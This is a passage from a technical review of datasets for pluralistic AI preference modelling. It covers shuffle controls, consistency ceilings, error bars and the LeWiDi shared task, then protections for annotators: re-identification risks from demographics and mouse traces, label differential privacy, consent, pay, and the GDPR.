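| Give each annotator another annotator's profile, and keep the swap for all their judgments | Profiles can still identify people | The model was recognising individuals |
| Redistribute each annotator's traces among their own judgments | Each person's usual speed and habits | The model did not use how they read each item |

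The profile swap has to give each annotator the same substitute profile throughout. If a developer assigns a new random profile to every judgment, the score may fall because the model can no longer distinguish individual annotators, and the test won't separate the effect of identity from that of demographics. For traces, it makes sense to shuffle only among items of similar length, since reading time depends heavily on length. In simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues, real response times gave better results than shuffled ones. On MultiPref, as described earlier, real times did no better than a random order.

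Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, combined shuffling with a test on unseen comments and unseen annotators. They used a hate speech dataset with about 50,000 comments and 11,000 annotators, and measured AUC, on which 50 is guessing and 100 is a perfect ranking. On one split of the data, a text-only model scored 64.7, shuffled demographics gave 64.5 and real demographics gave 66.0. On another, real demographics gave no improvement over text alone (both scored 92.3), and shuffled demographics gave 91.9.

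Demographics can therefore help with new people, at least slightly. But the clear gain came on a split with little disagreement in the training data and a lot in the test data, and a developer can't know how much people will disagree about new items until they rate them.

Cai and Zafarani's other test is well suited to preference data. They took pairs of annotators who had given the same comment opposite labels, and checked whether the model predicted a higher probability of "hateful" for the one who had chosen that label. A text-only model predicts the same probability for both. The model did better with real demographics than with shuffled ones. For a preference dataset, the pairs would be annotators who chose opposite responses to the same prompt.

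Before training a model, developers can use a similar shuffle to test whether it matters who answered. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) does this with the explanations annotators wrote for their labels. It randomly reassigned each item's explanations among the annotators who had written them, 5,000 times. On one dataset, annotator identity explained 3.9% of the variation in features of the explanations, compared with 0.6% after shuffling. On another, it explained 12.9%, compared with 0.7%. These annotators had stable habits that a model could learn.

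For models that only receive a prompt, *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) also tests a prompt with placebo attributes in place of demographic ones. If these irrelevant details change the answers as much as age or gender does, the longer prompt is probably causing the change.

### The ceiling set by people's inconsistency

No model can perfectly predict choices that people would not repeat. In the repeat test described earlier, people chose the same response 68% of the time. This had two possible explanations, which imply different ceilings on a model's accuracy. If people had a firm opinion about every pair but clicked at random 40% of the time, a model that knew everyone's preferences would be right in 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%, of cases. If they had firm opinions on only some pairs and chose at random on the rest, the best possible accuracy would be 68%. The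 ceiling therefore lies between 68% and 80%, and a model with 65% accuracy could be close to it.

The 68% comes from only 75 comparisons, so it could easily be off by 11 points. People who remember their first answer will also seem more consistent than they are, which makes the ceiling look too high.

A model that receives the behavioural trace of the judgment it is predicting can exceed this ceiling, because the trace may show which way an undecided person leaned that day. The model would then predict the label more accurately without representing the person's opinion any better.

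### Why group results need error bars

Observed shares are estimates too. If a population is evenly split, a correct prediction of 50% will differ from the observed share by an average of 19 percentage points when five people rate each item, 12 points when ten do, and 4 points when a hundred do.

Small groups have the widest margins of error. If 12 of 20 older annotators prefer A and a model predicts 45%, we can't conclude that the model is wrong, because the observed 60% could be off by about 21 points. Picking out the worst-served group also tends to exaggerate how poorly the model serves it. If a model served twelve groups equally well and each group's score had a standard error of 5 points, the worst-looking group would seem about 8 points worse than average by chance.

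Improvements also need error bars. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) uses a paired bootstrap, which draws 10,000 random samples from the data with replacement and compares the scores with and without demographics on each. The paper counts a difference as significant only if the 95% interval excludes zero. In a preference dataset, resampling whole annotators with all their judgments is safer, because one person's judgments are not independent of one another.

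### The Learning With Disagreements shared task

Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) is a competition to predict how people will disagree. In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) report that 15 teams submitted predictions to its third edition. The four datasets cover sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one statement follows from another, and none contains choices between AI responses.

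Teams could predict the share of annotators who gave each label, each annotator's own label, or both. To score predicted shares, the organisers used Wasserstein distance on rating scales and Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation distance, on unordered labels. They had previously used cross-entropy, a common training loss. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that cross-entropy can penalise errors unfairly when the aim is to reproduce disagreement. The organisers scored predictions of individual labels by error rate and, on rating scales, by the average error as a fraction of the scale's range.

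The table compares the best score on each dataset with a baseline that always makes the most common prediction. Lower scores are better, but the errors in shares are on different scales, so they can't be compared between datasets.

| Dataset | Items | Annotators | Shares: best system | Shares: baseline | Individuals: best system | Individuals: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 7,036 | 872 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
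| Irony | 18,778 | 506 | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrase | 500 | 4 | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Inference | 500 | 4 | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

On irony, the best system's estimate of the share of annotators who would call a reply ironic was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. The system predicted 71% of individual labels correctly, compared with 68% for the baseline. No other team was significantly better than the baseline on this second measure.

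The two systems that ranked highest overall, Opt-ICL and DeMeVa, gave a large language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels. In Opt-ICL's tests, these examples greatly improved predictions, while demographics had a negligible effect. Another team found demographics useful in a smaller model, especially nationality and ethnicity. The sarcasm data recorded only age and gender, with gaps, so it was a weak test of whether demographics help.

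The top three systems predicted each annotator's label and then added up the predictions to get the shares. This suited the competition, because every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data. However, a system can match the answers of five annotators from its training data by learning their habits, without being able to estimate what a population thinks. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that LeWiDi did not test predictions for new annotators.

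On the two small datasets, the leading systems also used explanations that annotators had written for their labels. If a system is given an annotator's explanation for the judgment it has to predict, it has information that a developer filling in missing votes would lack.

### What a dataset paper should report

Wu and Bodhwani propose a minimum standard for reporting results on pluralism. The list below adds items on data quality and controls.

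- **The claim:** whether the data should help a model cover views, follow a perspective or match shares, and whose opinions count.
- **The people:** how the researchers recruited them, how many are in each group and combination of groups, and any population weights.
- **The judgments:** the exact question, the source of the responses, and the number of judgments per item and per person.
- **The cleaning:** the rule for removing or discounting judgments, its effect on each group, and the main results without it.
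- **Consistency:** how often people gave the same answer to a repeated item, and after how long.
- **The predictions:** the distance measure, and whether the model's shares come from its internal probabilities, repeated answers or its own stated percentages, which can all differ.
- **The controls:** text-only and shuffled comparisons, and whether the test used new items, new annotators or both.
- **The results:** scores for each group and for contested items, with error bars.

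## Protecting annotators when data are stored and released

Publishing individual judgments with each annotator's background lets other researchers check whose opinions a dataset contains, but it also puts the annotators at risk, even if their names are removed. Someone might recognise an annotator from a combination of answers on the demographic form. A company could analyse mouse recordings to infer a trait that the annotator had chosen not to disclose. A developer could train a model to imitate one person's judgments, perhaps without asking them.

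### Identification from a combination of answers

PRISM's 1,500 participants came from 75 countries, an average of 20 per country. Suppose a release gives each person's country, one of two genders, one of five age bands and one of four levels of education. Each country then has 2 × 5 × 4 = 40 possible combinations, twice the average number of participants. If every combination were equally likely, 62% of people in a country with 20 participants would share theirs with nobody else from that country. Many countries had fewer than 20 participants, because 600 of the 1,500 belonged to census-matched samples in the UK and the US, according to the follow-up study *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

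A dataset is k-anonymous if everyone in it shares their combination of identifying attributes with at least k − 1 other people. With k = 5, someone who knows all of a participant's listed attributes cannot narrow the search to fewer than five records. The table shows how far a group of 20 people from one country falls short of that standard, again assuming equally likely cells.

| Released along with country | Cells | People per cell | Alone in their cell | In a cell of fewer than five |
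|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, five age bands, four education levels | 40 | 0.5 | 62% | Over 99% |
| Gender, five age bands | 10 | 2 | 14% | 89% |
| Gender, two age bands | 4 | 5 | 0.4% | 26% |

Even the last row fails, because although its cells average five people, a quarter of people are in cells with fewer than five. Researchers would have to merge more categories or leave those people out.

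If only one of 20 annotators is a woman over 55 with a doctorate, someone who knows she took part, such as a colleague or relative, can identify her record. Other attackers would need details rare enough to single her out in the whole population, since her country may have thousands of women like her. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites a well-known estimate that the combination of ZIP code, gender and date of birth is unique for about 87% of Americans. Even with k-anonymity, if all five people in a cell gave the same answer about religion, an attacker learns that answer without knowing whose record is whose.

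Small groups are the hardest to protect. Only 23 of the 5,002 annotators in the sample Orlikowski and colleagues used were non-binary, and adding age and education would probably make many of them the only person with their combination of traits. Merging them into a larger category would hide them, but then nobody could study their opinions separately. Fleisig and colleagues point out that members of a group facing serious persecution in their country may not be safe identifying themselves even to researchers.

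Free text is harder to anonymise than categorical data. The prompts and descriptions of values that PRISM participants wrote could mention a job, a town or an illness. Wen and Li tested how well AI agents with web search could identify people from text like this. They generated 822 interviews from public information about real people, removed direct identifiers, and asked the agents who was speaking. The five best systems were right 47% to 48% of the time. Wen and Li then masked the remaining named entities in a sample of interviews whose speakers the systems had identified. At least one system still identified the speaker in 85% of them.

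Those people had all publicised themselves on Reddit with links to their own pages, so they were easier to find than a typical annotator. When Wen and Li searched 1,250 real anonymised interviews about AI use, they verified matches for 43, or 3.4%. That rate is more realistic for ordinary participants, although scientists seem to be at greater risk. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) linked six of 24 scientist interviews from the same dataset to specific publications.

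### What mouse recordings reveal

Leiva, Arapakis and Iordanou (2021), in *My Mouse, My Rules*, recorded the cursor movements of 1,467 crowdworkers as they picked something from a page of Google results. Each person did this once, and the average recording had only 25 cursor positions. From these recordings, a small neural network predicted whether people outside its training data were over 35 and whether they were men or women. Given one older and one younger person, it would rank them correctly about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The figure for gender was 65%.

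These figures are rough because the test set had only about 147 people, and they are too low to support a confident claim about any one person. But the recordings were very short, whereas a PreferRead annotator uncovers hundreds of words in each of ten items. Annotators might also have withheld the trait on purpose, as PRISM's survey allowed. Leiva and colleagues cite research that detected neurodegenerative disorders from cursor movements, so a log collected to study reading could contain information about someone's health.

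Mouse movements can also help identify individuals. In *Temporal Image Representations for Mouse Dynamics Authentication*, Li, Devlen and Hou (2026) turned sequences of 125 mouse events into images and trained a model to check whether a sequence came from a particular user. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the system is set to wrongly accept strangers and wrongly reject the real user at the same rate. On four datasets of 10 to 28 people, their best overall method had equal error rates between 0.8% and 12.7%.

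The lowest rate came from people using their own computers, so the model may have identified them partly by their screens. In a laboratory study of 28 people using a standard mouse and monitor, the rate was 6.2%. The researchers trained their model on the first two-thirds of each session and tested it on the rest, which is easier than recognising someone on another day and another website.

An attacker may not need to train a model on a person's data to recognise them. In *User Authentication and Identity Inconsistency Detection via Mouse-trajectory Similarity Measurement*, Jin, Zhou and Liao (2023) trained a model to judge whether two recordings of mouse movements came from the same person, then tested it on people who were not in the training data. It ranked a pair from one person above a pair from two people about 94% of the time. The data came from 130 users in different settings, which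 may have made some of the mismatched pairs easy to tell apart. Still, a company with named recordings from its own website could use such a model to look for its customers in a public annotation dataset.

A match alone would rarely identify an annotator. With an error rate of 5%, comparing one named recording with 300 annotators would produce about 15 false matches as well as the real one. But if the dataset also gave each annotator's gender and one of five age bands, only one or two of the false matches would typically share the named person's gender and age band, leaving two or three candidates including the real person. Demographics and traces together can therefore come much closer to identifying someone than either would alone.

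### Models that imitate an annotator

A person's judgments can become recognisable as they accumulate. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* used a dataset in which four people judged whether one statement followed from another and explained each answer. The researchers converted each label and explanation into a list of numbers and subtracted the part that reflected the item's text. A classifier then identified the right annotator 57% of the time from a single annotation, against 25% by guessing, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 annotations by the same person. The annotators remained almost perfectly recognisable after the researchers removed measurable habits of style, such as the length of explanations.

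The researchers then trained language models to imitate each annotator, first fine-tuning a model on hundreds of that person's annotations. Next, they trained it to favour the person's own answer over another annotator's to the same item, using pairs with the same label so that it would learn how the person reasoned. One model matched the target's labels 63% of the time, up from 47% with no history. A classifier that examined its outputs in groups assigned the intended annotator an average probability of 87%.

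Single imitations were much less convincing. When an AI judge compared one output with four real annotations, it matched the output to the intended annotator 33% of the time on this task and 56% of the time on a paraphrase task. The study also had only eight annotators, all of whom wrote explanations. A click on response A or B carries far less information, and the study did not test whether clicks alone would be enough.

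In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate each of 530 participants using their PRISM profiles. Overall, the simulated participants ranked the four chatbots in roughly the same order as the real ones, but they agreed with individual participants' judgments far less than those participants agreed with themselves. Even an inaccurate imitation can do harm, because a developer might ask it about politics or religion and attribute the answers to a real person who never gave an opinion.

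Kirk and colleagues also trained a personalised chatbot that stores a separate set of learned numbers for each participant. Deleting someone's ratings from the dataset would not remove those numbers. Participants liked this chatbot only slightly more than one trained on everyone's pooled ratings, so developers should ask whether such a small benefit justifies keeping a model of each person.

### What each protection costs

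Every protection removes something that pluralistic modelling could use.

| Protection | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer or coarser questions | Fewer unique people | Small groups disappear into larger ones |
| Trace summaries instead of raw logs | Less to match with other recordings | Nobody can apply a different reading measure later |
| Restricted access | Keeps the detail but limits who sees it | Fewer people can check the results |
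| Anonymous collection | No history that links a person's answers | No consistency checks, personal models or follow-up studies |
| Random noise on labels | Each recorded answer becomes deniable | Estimates become less precise, especially for small groups |

Asking fewer questions may reduce accuracy only slightly. Fleisig and colleagues found that three questions predicted toxicity ratings about as well as a full demographic form. An average of 31 annotators shared each combination of answers to those three questions, while most combinations from the full set of questions belonged to one person. The standard deviation for the three questions was 142, however, so a few combinations must have been very common and many others rare. Fleisig and colleagues also suggest replacing some demographic questions with less direct ones. For example, the social media someone uses may be a rough guide to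 their age, though such substitutes can introduce their own biases.

PreferRead's path lengths, word coverage and duration bins are trace summaries, and the bins also hide how fast a person reads. Li and colleagues tested milder reductions. In the laboratory study, keeping only a drawing of the cursor's path, without timing or screen position, raised the error rate from 6.2% to 17.8%, which is still far better than guessing. PreferRead's summaries should reveal less than a drawing, but researchers would have to test this before relying on it.

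Adding noise to cursor positions is a less dependable protection than it first appears. Leiva and colleagues inserted a false position beside each real one, and shifts of a quarter of a pixel were enough to reduce their model to guessing age and gender. When they retrained the model on noisy recordings, it recovered to 61% for age and 63% for gender. They still call the method robust, but the noise removed almost none of the risk of revealing gender once the model was retrained.

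If data are collected anonymously, researchers keep no code linking one person's answers to each other. They could in theory still estimate an average preference from response times, but PRISM-X would have been impossible because it depended on finding the same people two years later. A more practical compromise is to keep the linking code and release the data in two parts. The public part would contain labels and broad demographic groups. Approved researchers could get detailed profiles and traces if they agreed not to identify anyone or train a model of an individual.

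### Adding noise to labels

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, apply label differential privacy to preference data. The guarantee is that changing one label can make any particular output at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times more likely, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. (A looser version allows a small extra probability.)

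One way to achieve this is randomised response. The annotator's computer sometimes reverses the choice before sending it, so the developer never knows whether a given label is real. It keeps the true label with probability

$$s = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$, $s$ is 0.731. If 60% of people prefer response A, the share of recorded labels for A is

$$q = 0.731 \times 0.6 + 0.269 \times 0.4 = 0.546$$

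Because the developer knows how often labels flip, it can recover the true share:

$$p = \frac{q - (1 - s)}{2s - 1} = \frac{0.546 - 0.269}{0.462} = 0.60$$

Omitting the correction would be especially damaging in a dataset about disagreement, because a unanimous group would appear split 73% to 27% and a model would learn a minority opinion that nobody holds. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore designed a training loss that accounts for the flipped labels.

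The correction removes the bias but multiplies the sampling error by about 2.2, so matching the original precision would take nearly five times as many people.

| People in the group | 95% margin of error, true labels | With randomised response |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±7 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±21 points |
| 20 | ±21 points | ±47 points |

The noise adds about 4 points to the margin of error for a group of 1,000 and 26 points for a group of 20. This brings the smaller group's margin to 47 points, so the 20 people's labels are almost useless for estimating what their group thinks.

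A developer whom annotators trust could instead keep the true labels and add noise during training. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the extra error is then inversely proportional to the number of labels, rather than to its square root, so four times as many labels would cut it to a quarter instead of a half. This approach adds much less error for a large dataset, but it protects annotators only if the developer releases the trained model and not the labels. The advantage also shrinks for small groups. A separate model for a group with one-hundredth of the labels would have 100 times the extra error with this approach and 10 times with randomised response.

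The guarantee covers each label separately, not all the labels a person gives. If ten of a person's labels reflect the same political outlook, together they could make an attacker's evidence of that outlook up to $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times stronger. Chowdhury and colleagues also assume that the prompts are public. That suits a dataset with preset prompts, but in PRISM, what a person chose to ask may reveal more than how they rated the reply.

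Flipping labels interferes with other steps in building a pluralistic dataset. A perfectly consistent annotator who judged the same item twice would appear to agree with themselves only 61% of the time at $\varepsilon = 1$, because the computer might flip either answer. Researchers would have to measure consistency before flipping the labels. They would also have to withhold the reading paths. PreferRead's annotators usually returned last to the response they chose, so publishing their paths beside the flipped labels would help people infer the original labels.

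### Consent, pay and monitoring

De Langis and colleagues obtained informed consent and anonymised their data before analysis. They warn that mouse tracking could reveal who took part. A notice that the site records activity will not make that risk clear to every annotator. A consent form should explain that mouse movements may reveal age or health, list who will receive the recordings, and ask separately for permission to train a model to imitate the annotator. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* recommends using such models only with appropriate consent, and never to infer private attributes.

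People may accept being asked about their preferences more readily than having them inferred. In PRISM-X, participants preferred personalisation based on their stated preferences to personalisation based on their demographics, chat history or psychological profile. Kirk and colleagues also asked participants for consent to link their new answers to their old ones, which is good practice when a study adds information that people could not have anticipated.

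Consent is less free when workers lose pay by withdrawing. Leiva and colleagues let participants stop at any time but didn't pay those who did. The sum was only 20 cents, but a worker halfway through an hour-long task would lose more by stopping. It would be fairer to pay workers who stop for the items they completed, and to offer anyone who declines tracking an ordinary interface at the same rate. Pay per item should also be higher when an interface slows workers down. If blurred text turns a 10-minute task paying $3 into a 15-minute one, hourly pay falls from $18 to $12.

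A company that collects traces to improve its data could also use them to rank workers by speed, dock their pay or dismiss them. Someone who reads slowly because of a disability would have good reason to fear being recorded, and people who know they are being watched may read differently. Before collecting traces, companies should decide whether managers can see them, and tell workers what they decided. If traces do influence pay or dismissal, workers should be able to see the evidence and dispute it.

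### Sensitive traits in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, applies to information about anyone whom others could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. It still applies to a dataset that replaces names with codes if someone could reconnect the two. The regulation can also apply to organisations outside the EU when they monitor the behaviour of people inside it, and recording an annotator's mouse movements may well count as monitoring.

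Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of certain sensitive data unless an exception applies. These include data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, or religious or philosophical beliefs, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Age, gender, education and country are not included, so a demographic form can mix ordinary questions with ones that need much stronger justification. Preference judgments could also fall under Article 9 if a person's choices between answers about abortion or immigration reveal their politics. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information can count as sensitive even when it reveals a protected trait only indirectly.

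Mouse recordings are a less obvious case because the regulation's definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics, but Article 9 covers biometric data only when an organisation processes them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". Article 9 would probably apply to recordings used to check whether the same worker is still at the keyboard, but probably not to the same recordings used to measure how much of a response someone read.

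Explicit consent is one exception to the prohibition. The consent must be freely given, which is doubtful when a worker would lose the job by refusing. Another exception covers scientific research, but it needs a basis in EU or national law and safeguards such as collecting no more data than the research requires.

Annotators can withdraw consent at any time, and the regulation requires withdrawing to be as easy as agreeing. Researchers can delete a person's rows from their own servers if they still have the linking code, and they can ask approved users to do the same. They can't recall copies of a public dataset that others have downloaded, so annotators need to know this before they start.
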